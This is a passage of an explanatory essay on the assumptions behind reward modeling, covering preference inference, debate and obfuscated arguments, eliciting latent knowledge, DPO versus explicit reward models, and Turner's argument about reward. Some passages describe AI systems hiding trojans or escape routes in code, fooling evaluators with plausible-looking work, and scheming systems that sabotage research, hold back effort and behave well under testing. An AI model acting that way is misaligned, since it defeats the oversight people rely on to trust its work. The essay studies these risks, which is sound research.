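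Leike was least certain about evaluation without feedback from the real world. Programmers usually judge code partly by running it. But if an AI system may have hidden a trojan in its code, or instructions for escaping its restricted environment, reviewers have to find the flaw before they run anything. Rice's theorem, a result from 1951, shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it has a given behavioral property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Leike concluded that it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find what was hidden in it.

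## The case against the two assumptions

Critics of the first assumption question how much a person's behavior reveals about what they want, while critics of the second point to work that is harder to judge than to produce. Few critics make both objections. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone never reveals preferences, but they take no position on whether judging is easier than doing. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, mainly attacks the second assumption. Paul Christiano defends it, although he also helped identify two of its most serious problems.

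### What a person's choices leave open

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann model the person as two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behavior, and it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy p(R).

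Suppose Dana can have tea or coffee every morning and always takes tea. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How Dana chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the highest value |
| Anti-rational, likes coffee | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lowest value |
| Indifferent, acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the values |

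Watching Dana in new situations doesn't show which of the first two explanations is right. Suppose the menu also has juice, worth 0.5 to the rational Dana, who loves tea, and −0.5 to the anti-rational Dana, who loves coffee. When the tea runs out, the rational Dana takes juice over coffee because 0.5 is more than coffee's 0. The anti-rational Dana also takes juice, because −0.5 is less than 0. Their choices match in every situation because the two minus signs cancel. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat its negative, then −p applied to −R gives p(R).

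The difference matters when a machine tries to help, because a competent assistant that accepted the second explanation would bring Dana coffee. More data would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and any reward function still fits that behavior when paired with a suitable planner. Drawing on an earlier theorem, they show that whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it cannot rule out.

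### Why the simpler explanation is no better

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach using a standard formal measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. The approach fails to rule out the anti-rational Dana, because a program that describes the rational Dana needs only two extra minus signs to describe her opposite, which makes the two explanations almost equally simple.

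The habit explanation is a harder case because it is probably simpler than the truth. Every explanation has to reproduce all of Dana's behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. The habit explanation is that description plus a reward of zero. Another absurd explanation is about as short. It combines a reward of 1 for whatever Dana does in each situation with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, which implies that Dana never makes a mistake.

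A preference for simplicity favors the absurd explanations of her behavior over the true one, which has to contain more because it must separate her mistakes from her wishes and state how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of those buyers would have to state how much the irrelevant number changed each bid, and the bids alone don't contain that information.

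Program length depends on the programming language, so these results hold only for languages that can express operations such as negation briefly, as ordinary ones can. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is more complex, based on the many failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality, but the sign-flipping result doesn't depend on this conjecture.

People nevertheless routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people usually reach for what they like. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will settle the rest.

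Looking at how a person reasons could also help show what they want. In their poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet with a full house, which only four tens would beat. She may want the money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confident play as a sign that he holds them. An observer who knew whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's manner could tell which she wanted. With a human brain, though, someone must first work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that is another problem of interpretation.

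### Whether explicit feedback escapes the problem

Leike and colleagues cited this result in 2018 as a reason not to rely on inverse reinforcement learning. They added that acting is a slow way to communicate. Telling a machine that you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it at eight for several days while the machine watches. Reward modeling lets users answer questions about what they want instead of demonstrating it.

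But an answer is also behavior, and the same ambiguity applies to it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a user prefers item a to item b with probability sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)). A perverse user who tends to pick the worse item might choose a with probability sigmoid(s(b) − s(a)), where s gives the user's true values. If s is the negative of r, the two formulas are identical. For example, a user who scores the items at 2.0 and 0.5 picks a with probability 0.82, and so does a perverse user who values them at −2.0 and −0.5. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two users, and the learned reward has the right sign only because the formula assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer.

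That is a normative assumption, and it is very safe when someone deliberately answers a direct question. Someone who knows that their clicks will train an assistant has little reason to click on the worse answer. Explicit feedback therefore rules out the perverse user, who is the most alarming theoretical case but also the least likely to occur.

Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose one user wants correct answers but takes a confident tone as a sign of correctness, and so gives tone 0.6 times as much weight as correctness. Another user gives tone the same weight because they enjoy it. Both make the same choices, so the reward model learns to reward confidence for both, although the first user would call this a mistake. The formula allows for random errors but treats every consistent tendency as something the user wants. The usual test, predicting user judgments left out of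 training, cannot reveal the error because the model predicts those judgments correctly.

With more time and more facts, the first user might stop preferring confidence. It is reasonable to treat these later judgments as the true ones, but that is another assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that some people revise their view of what is rational after hearing an argument. A designer therefore has to decide which answers to count.

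Leike and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty. They note that people often give rewards that depend on what the agent is currently doing, and they would like algorithms to learn how people actually give feedback. They call this a bootstrapping problem, because an algorithm that can't yet interpret feedback has to learn from it. They suggest starting with familiar forms of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and using them to teach the system to understand others. The assumptions behind the familiar forms then carry over to how the system interprets the new ones.

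Language models may supply some of the missing assumptions, because they have probably learned how people usually distinguish wishes from mistakes. Someone still has to decide that this distinction is right and train the reward model on what the user meant instead of what the user clicked. The result weakens the first assumption without refuting it. Intentions may be learnable from data together with a good enough account of how people give feedback, but if the account is wrong, more data will not correct it.

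In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a further problem that remains even when a machine has learned someone's wishes correctly. A person who makes mistakes gets less of what they want than a perfectly rational person would, so an assistant that knows the person's reward function and can override their choices expects a better result if it takes over. The formal model cannot represent an interest in deciding for oneself. Reward modeling could in principle capture this interest, because users can give low scores to behavior that takes decisions away from them, provided they notice it.

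### Programs that halt

The second assumption draws support from the belief that P ≠ NP. Wentworth objects that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief therefore implies that some easily checked problems are hard to solve, but it does not show how many of the tasks people care about are easy to check.

He also offers a task that is harder to check than to do. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is trivial. For example, it could print one word and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

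The two halves of this comparison involve different programs, since the writer can choose the one that is easiest to understand, while the checker must deal with whatever arrives. For one fixed program, a checker is never worse off than someone answering the question alone, because the checker can ignore the submitted answer and work out their own. A user of an AI system has to judge only the program in front of them, and can refuse it if its behavior is unclear. Christiano compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. It is very difficult to measure a pile that exceeds six inches by a ten-millionth of an inch, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

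This answers the example as stated, but refusing unclear work protects the user only if the user can tell that it is unclear. Wentworth replied that a producer trying to get a bad program accepted will look for one that seems obviously fine, so the user will have no reason to send it back.

### Refrigerators and chairs

In Wentworth's refrigerator example, a buyer has no test for the right choice. The buyer wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values. To treat this as a problem in NP, they would need a procedure that accepts a refrigerator exactly when it meets that standard, and nobody can write one. A perfect simulation of the buyer wouldn't provide one, because neither what people say nor what they buy matches their long-term values. Even a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best would rest on assumptions about those values that the buyer could not check.

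One reader replied that Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses. Complexity theory studies how much computation precisely stated tasks take. Choosing a refrigerator is not a precisely stated task, so its difficulty has nothing to do with computation. The reply is right about complexity theory, but it also means that theorems about NP cannot support the second assumption for such tasks.

Reward modeling would use the buyer's reactions to refrigerators instead of a written test. Those reactions may leave out things the buyer cares about but would notice only years later. The reward model can be no better than the reactions at capturing what the buyer wants, so the objection to the second assumption also supports the objection to the first.

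Wentworth thinks manufactured goods normally have flaws that buyers miss. He expects that if he investigated almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it needed to be in some way he hadn't noticed when he bought it. A desk and chair can hold a person's neck at a bad angle without feeling wrong, and by the time the neck hurts, the cause is no longer obvious. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice.

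Other readers answered that noticing a sore neck is still far easier than building a chair. This successfully defends the assumption as worded, because Leike and his coauthors claim only that evaluation is easier than production. But the method also requires users to notice the properties that matter by the time they give feedback, which can be too hard even if it is easier than production. Wentworth similarly argues that people cannot safely leave an AI system's alignment to someone else if their survival depends on even one property of the system that they cannot check.

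### When the producer wants to impress

In online discussions in 2022, Christiano and Wentworth argued about whether evaluation is still easier than production when the producer is optimizing for the evaluator's approval, as the policy does in reward modeling.

Christiano argued from ordinary experience that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often uncover fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit, and users can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. Wentworth answered that these tasks look easy because evaluators face little penalty for missing a fault. If missing an error in a paper carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would think themselves competent to review. Christiano replied that under the same penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating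 work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

The share of cheating a reviewer needs to catch depends on how much harm a missed case would do. A reviewer who catches a third of all cheating can make it a losing strategy for a policy that goes through thousands of training episodes, but gives little protection against a single irreversible act.

They also disagreed about deliberately hidden flaws. Christiano granted that checking a whole program for security holes is harder than writing a secure one, because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender must watch everything. He proposed adding a second AI system to look for flaws. Finding a flaw may be very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the trick once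 someone pointed it out.

Wentworth doubted that this showed much, because people would also fail to notice when a correct report was hard to confirm. He suggested that juries often hear a lawyer explain a real fault in the other side's case and still cannot tell who is right. In response, Christiano proposed looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, a person who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. That is a strong check on software, but much of the work people would like to delegate has no equivalent test.

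The most direct exchange was about proposals for aligning AI. Wentworth asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page document that a human evaluator would accept as a good proposal. He argued that only a tiny fraction of these would be good, because being good is a further, complicated condition beyond looking good. A system that searches for approval would therefore almost certainly find a persuasive proposal that doesn't work. Christiano objected that the same reasoning would apply to human authors, who also try to produce convincing work and yet often produce good work. He thought fooling people was clearly easier than doing good work in a short evaluation, but that good work would soon become the easier way to win approval in a long one where well-informed critics point out holes.

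Counting documents is a weak guide, because no author draws them at random. The outcome depends on which acceptable documents a particular producer finds first, and that depends on its training and on how closely the evaluator looks. Wentworth's better reply to the comparison with human authors was that people writing their own proposals can examine their own reasoning and show enough of it for colleagues to judge, so they and their colleagues can trust the process as well as the document. An AI system may reach its conclusions in an unfamiliar way, and may find it easier to invent a plausible line of reasoning than to follow one.

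By the end, Christiano thought that better evaluation steadily improves the prospects for delegation, while Wentworth thought that it helps little until evaluation is nearly perfect. Leike, who took part in the same discussion, took a position between theirs. He agreed that people will eventually be unable to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He said that ordinary reward modeling would be enough for a first system that does useful alignment research if unaided people could reliably reject every bad proposal, but he doubted that they could. He hoped that people with AI assistants could do it. They could reject many good proposals as long as they accepted no bad ones, since generating more takes only computation.

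### Flaws that no critic can find

Christiano's answer depends on a critic who can find the flaw, but in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe arguments whose flaw nobody can find, including the person who made them. They had tested debate on physics questions, with people in place of AI systems, and found that dishonest debaters could often construct a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but could only tell the judge that each step had a small chance of being wrong. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is faulty, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

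Long arguments are hard to avoid. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer in a short computation whose steps people cannot judge. The same computation may be too long for even the AI system to produce when it is rewritten in steps people can judge. Debate is meant to avoid this problem by having the judge follow only one path through the argument, so someone has to know which path leads to the error.

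For example, it is possible to know that a number is not prime without knowing any of its factors. If N is an odd prime, then 2 raised to the power N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 15, 2 to the 14th power is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. More reliable tests based on the same principle work for enormous numbers whose factors may be infeasible to find.

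Barnes and Christiano apply this to RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The honest debater uses a test to show that it is not prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but doesn't know which. If he could always tell which side the smallest factor was on, he could halve the range each time and find the factor in about a thousand steps. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the proof that the test works must be wrong without saying which, so the two positions look much alike to the judge.

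They do not think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one is no evidence that none exists. Their physics arguments contained no similar sign that a flaw would be hard to find. A debater defending a wrong answer picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues for that claim, then repeats the procedure. After enough rounds, the accepted claims together support the wrong answer, and several of them are false, but nobody knows which. Honest arguments on the same questions were also long and could fail at a single step.

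Real debaters have limited computing power, unlike the perfect players in the earlier theory of debate. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with this limit, people can trust only what the debaters have the resources to verify. That still includes arguments too large for a person to check unaided, but they doubt that it covers many important decisions.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike accepts that such tasks are counterexamples to the rule that evaluation is easier, and says recursive reward modeling will not work well on them. He doesn't think primality is one of them. An AI assistant can explain how the statistical tests work, and the user can accept a test result as sufficient evidence without asking for a factor. This works because mathematicians have proved the tests reliable in a form that people can follow. In the physics debates, the honest side often had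 only an expert's intuition from experience and no comparable proof.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial repair by changing the critic's task. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The breakdown also has to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates should not change the main conclusion. With software, for example, the prover would have to supply enough tests that the code is probably correct even if the estimator has some doubt about each one.

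The method has two proved guarantees. The first is that an honest prover with a stable breakdown into solvable parts can win against any dishonest estimator. The second is that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one that uses obfuscated arguments, with about as much computation as its opponent. A thousand-step argument that a single error would destroy fails the stability requirement, so the estimator can reject it without locating the error.

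The method rejects true claims that have only fragile support. The first guarantee requires the prover to have at least one stable argument, and some correct answers may have none. Rejecting those answers is a good way to fail if the aim is to avoid being misled, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use everything an AI system knows. The proofs don't establish how often true answers to useful questions have stable arguments, which is an empirical question.

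### Knowing without being able to explain

An AI system might also know something important that it cannot put into any argument people can follow. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021 under the name eliciting latent knowledge. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* discusses a hypothetical case, an AI system that predicts biological processes in great detail but is poor at explaining them. It could design a drug by predicting the drug's effects on the body. People could not tell from the design whether the drug was safe, even with the help of equally capable AI assistants. Human trials would reveal many problems but not harm that takes decades to appear.

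In this case producing the drug is easier than evaluating it, even without dishonesty or careless users. The reward model would learn from judgments that leave out the slow side effects, so the policy would have no incentive to avoid them, even though it could predict them.

Leike responds by proposing to reject work that comes without adequate evidence. Suppose a system writes code that works only if a certain number is prime, and has a reliable hunch that it is but no proof. An assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and the user can then throw the code away. This is safe whether the hunch is sound or the system is trying to slip in a bug. But users lose good work and have to use something slower or do the job themselves. He thinks large losses of this kind might be acceptable for an AI system that does alignment research inside a laboratory and doesn't compete in a market.

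The reply is stronger for code than for medicine because a programmer can usually ask for a version whose correctness is easier to show. A patient with a fatal disease may have no alternative drug and would be under great pressure to accept the unexplained one. The rule also requires users to recognize which evidence is missing. With the drug, they or an assistant would have to think of the slow side effects.

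Leike also doubted that the problem was common. In 2022 he compared the flaws that OpenAI's models could detect in their own answers with the flaws they mentioned when asked for a critique. A large gap would have suggested that the models were not reporting everything they could detect. The gap was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as the models grew. Those models worked on tasks that people could judge for themselves, so the result is weak evidence about a system that understands biology better than any biologist. He mentioned early work on reading a model's beliefs directly from its internal activity as another possible remedy.

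### Which alignment research people can judge

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people judge the results, whereas much of this dispute treats it as a single task that is either easy to evaluate or not. His goal is an AI system that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Leike had proposed this as a more modest target than aligning a superintelligence directly.

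Some of this research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. This work is the easiest to evaluate, provided that the number measures the right thing. A larger share resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers have to judge, without a single number to go by, whether an experiment was worth doing and what its result means. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating this kind of work, because scientists have a good record of doing so in physics and biology. They can test an interpretation with another experiment, and can often check the mathematics formally.

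He worries most about conceptual research, which he defines as work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples from outside alignment are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future. Within alignment, he includes overall safety strategies, analyses of how AI might cause harm, and the original recursive reward modeling proposal. People have disagreed about such questions for a very long time, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their field is any good. A theory that makes testable predictions doesn't count as conceptual, however abstract it is, so Einstein's relativity would belong with experimental science.

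The division suggests that Christiano and Wentworth were often thinking of different work. Christiano's examples include computer hardware, software and physics, where an experiment can expose a bad product. Wentworth is most concerned with work where the main difficulty is knowing what questions to ask. Leike's comparison with peer review supports optimism about judging research that reviewers can test against data, but much less optimism about judging a plan that nobody can try out beforehand.

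Carlsmith also distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines what produced it, for instance by studying how a model behaves on tasks people can check or by inspecting its internal workings. People rely on both when they judge human colleagues, whom they usually believe to be trying to do good research. They have less evidence about what AI systems are trying to do, so they need to inspect the work itself more closely. Breaking an evaluation into small pieces may not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could assess a new result in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them.

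He plans to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve both kinds of evaluation before relying on AI systems for conceptual research. Automated researchers could run many experiments on debate, other forms of assisted evaluation, and ways to inspect a model's reasoning. He thinks this route can probably reach an expert-level system without major conceptual advances that only argument can assess, though he is not certain. He is also encouraged that companies face many of the same evaluation problems when they automate other research, and so have a commercial reason to solve them.

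The plan becomes much riskier if the AI systems are scheming, which means deliberately working against their developers to gain power. Such a system could sabotage its research, hold back its best work, and behave well in the tests meant to show how far to trust it. Evidence about how the work was produced would then be much less useful, and people would have to rely on checking the work itself. Carlsmith thinks this might be possible for experimental research but is less hopeful about conceptual research. He argues that if developers depend on systems they believe to be scheming, they should first look for another plan, such as slowing the development of more capable AI.

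## The case against a separate reward model

The 2018 proposal places a reward model between the user and the policy, partly to reduce the amount of feedback the user must give and partly to keep the agent's goal in a component that people can test separately. Later work challenges both reasons. A language model can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, so it is unclear what the extra network contributes. Some alignment researchers also argue that even knowing the reward perfectly would not reveal what a trained agent is trying to do.

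### Training on comparisons directly

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived a simpler method, DPO, from the objective that RLHF already used for language models.

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy gives to answer y when the prompt is x. Let π_ref be the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

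average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over all answers of π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]. Give each answer the weight π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the total of these weights. Dividing by Z turns the weights into a probability distribution:

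π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

With a little algebra, the objective then becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). Z does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*, which multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

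Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives a probability of 0.25 to answer a and 0.75 to answer b, the rewards are 2.0 and 0.5, and β is 1. The weights are 0.25 × e² = 1.85 and 0.75 × e^0.5 = 1.24, so Z is 3.08. The best policy chooses a with probability 0.60 and b with probability 0.40. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the probability of choosing a rises to 0.87.

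Knowing Z would also make it possible to work backward from a policy to the reward for which it is best. Solving the formula for r gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

A real language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to add up Z. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels:

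P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β ln(π*(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) − β ln(π*(b | x) / π_ref(b | x))).

In the example, ln(0.60/0.25) is about 0.87 and ln(0.40/0.75) is about −0.63. Their difference is 1.5, the same as between the original rewards, so the predicted probability is again 0.82.

The right-hand side now contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to minimize −ln P over the user's comparisons. This is the ordinary reward-model loss, applied to the policy. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. As with a reward model, a wrongly ranked pair causes a larger change. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

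The shortcut doesn't limit which preferences the method can represent. Under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of the form β ln(π/π_ref). The two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, which affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

DPO needs no reward network, no reinforcement learning and no sampling of answers during training. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with proximal policy optimization. It matched or improved on RLHF in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

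The trained policy still defines an implicit reward model, which scores any answer as β ln(π/π_ref). Developers can test it on held-out comparisons, as they would test an explicit one. But the score and the behavior come from the same network, so developers can't correct one without changing the other, or reuse the reward model to train a better policy later. Overoptimization also remains a danger without the separate network.

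### What the detour adds

If comparisons are the only evidence about what the user wants, a reward model trained on them can't add to that evidence, even by scoring new answers. Yet developers of the most capable models nearly always trained a reward model first. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) started from this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They proved that training the policy directly on comparisons produces the same policy as training a reward model first, provided that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and that training finds the exact optimum.

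Their experiments came close to these conditions and gave a different result. They trained Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. The direct route was ordinary DPO. For the two-stage route, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same model and adding only one layer to produce the score. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst of each set. The two routes used the same optimizer and settings and differed only in their training pairs.

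GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged the finished policies on 600 posts. The two-stage policies had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this lead stayed about the same when both routes used smaller fractions of the data. The reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO, with no new human feedback. To rule out the possibility that the two-stage policies had merely found ways to score well with GPT-4o, Swamy and colleagues also measured the training objective directly, and the two-stage policies still did better.

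They considered five explanations and found each one insufficient.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| Training on the policy's own answers is more useful. | The labels for those answers come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they add no information. |
| DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference. | Adding a KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap in earlier studies, and both routes here used the same regularizer. |
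| Extra examples make the optimization easier, even if they are redundant. | Nearly tripling the number of examples scored by the reward model barely improved the policy. |
| Reward models make better use of varied data. | The reward model still improved a DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single narrow source. |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which leaves the underlying difference unexplained. |

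They favor an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a system can judge answers and how well it can produce them. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy needs the right direction at every square. The judge can learn its rule quickly from comparisons between successful paths and all others, while the policy needs comparisons that cover the whole maze to learn the directions.

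Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. A reward model can therefore learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that satisfies it. This restricts the search to policies that are optimal under some simple reward function. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are not optimal under any such function.

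A policy has a harder task than a reward model of the same size. Every reward function corresponds to a policy and vice versa, but turning a reward into a policy is much harder than the reverse, because it means solving a reinforcement learning problem rather than taking a logarithm. In summarization, the policy has to choose each word in light of everything that could follow it, while the reward model only has to score the finished summary.

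Some evidence suggests that summarization has such a gap. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that removing the gap would eliminate the two-stage route's advantage, and they tested this in two ways.

In one test, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan. The reward model improved the DPO policy's win rate by only about one percentage point. In the other, the true score was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the answer in the same order. A perfect judge would need to know every reference summary, and a policy with the same knowledge could copy them. Here the reward model brought no improvement, although another pass of DPO over the original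 data helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

These are good tests because the prediction could have failed. However, the ROUGE-L result has another possible explanation. A reward model that can't see the reference summaries may be inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model would not help, regardless of why reward models usually do.

### Judging without being able to write

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares how well explicit and implicit reward models rank answers. The two can share the same starting model, data and loss, but an explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the answer's words. Earlier studies had found that implicit models usually generalize worse.

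Razin and colleagues disproved one suggested reason, that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. To rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ, the policy may need to raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1.5 and β at 1, the factor is about 4.5. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a policy that produces one about 4.5 times in a billion can still rank every correct answer above every incorrect one.

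They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every vertex of a graph exactly once. The 2018 paper had used them as an example of a problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Each prompt described a graph with at least one such cycle, and the model had to tell a correct cycle from an incorrect ordering of the same vertices. Both reward models started from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. On new graphs, the implicit reward model reached 99.3 percent accuracy and the explicit one 98.0 percent. Yet the language model behind the implicit reward could not generate a single correct cycle, even for graphs it had trained on.

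They trace the usual weakness of implicit models to reliance on surface wording instead. Training that raises the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of others that could have taken its place, including paraphrases. An explicit model scores its internal representation of an answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

The effect can be large. In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both kinds scored perfectly on new statements paired with the original responses. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still scored perfectly, but the implicit ones fell to about 2 percent accuracy. Guessing would give 50 percent, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the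 wording was unfamiliar.

The differences were smaller in more realistic tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy at choosing the better of two answers.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
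| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better when the wording changed, but implicit ones scored ten points higher when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. In the last row, both score so close to chance that the tie is little evidence either way. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for the implicit models' advantage in unfamiliar domains and leave it to future work.

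Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may explain why reward modeling often trains better policies than DPO, but the two papers conflict over why implicit reward models are less accurate. Swamy and colleagues also found lower accuracy and took it as evidence for the gap explanation, because an implicit model has to learn something as complicated as a policy. The result on Hamiltonian cycles is strong evidence against this, since few tasks have a wider gap and the implicit model did slightly better than the explicit one. The result fits the explanation based on wording, because every answer lists the same vertices and there are no paraphrases to misjudge.

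An implicit model's sensitivity to surface wording could also explain part of the difference between the trained policies. In the ROUGE-L test, the exact words determined the score, so this sensitivity would have done little harm. Both explanations therefore predict the result. The result for two-word summaries supports Swamy and colleagues' explanation more clearly. Razin and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with one-word answers, implicit models can do no better than guessing on words absent from training, while explicit models can still succeed. Short answers alone should therefore not remove the explicit model's advantage, although a large training set leaves few words unseen.

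A separate reward model is thus unnecessary for learning from comparisons, but in these experiments, using one usually gave better results from the same comparisons. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to grow on tasks that require long plans, such as the tasks AI agents perform. Those tasks would matter more for the 2018 proposal than summarization does.

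### What a trained agent pursues

A separate reward model may be a poor guide to a policy's goals, even where it trains a better policy. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that it is a mistake to assume an agent trained on a reward will want that reward. Turner, who wrote his PhD on reinforcement learning, had once assumed this himself.

His argument concerns methods such as proximal policy optimization, which adjust the policy directly. In these methods, the reward determines how training changes the network. Actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations, as do the internal computations that produced them. The agent doesn't need to represent the reward or care about it for this to happen.

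Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. If its goal is now to have clean rooms, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because the reward from pressing it would train the robot to seek button presses and gradually replace that goal.

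Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets a reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its surroundings, the same training favors agents that seek reward, the goal or red things. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet few people make that their main aim. Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

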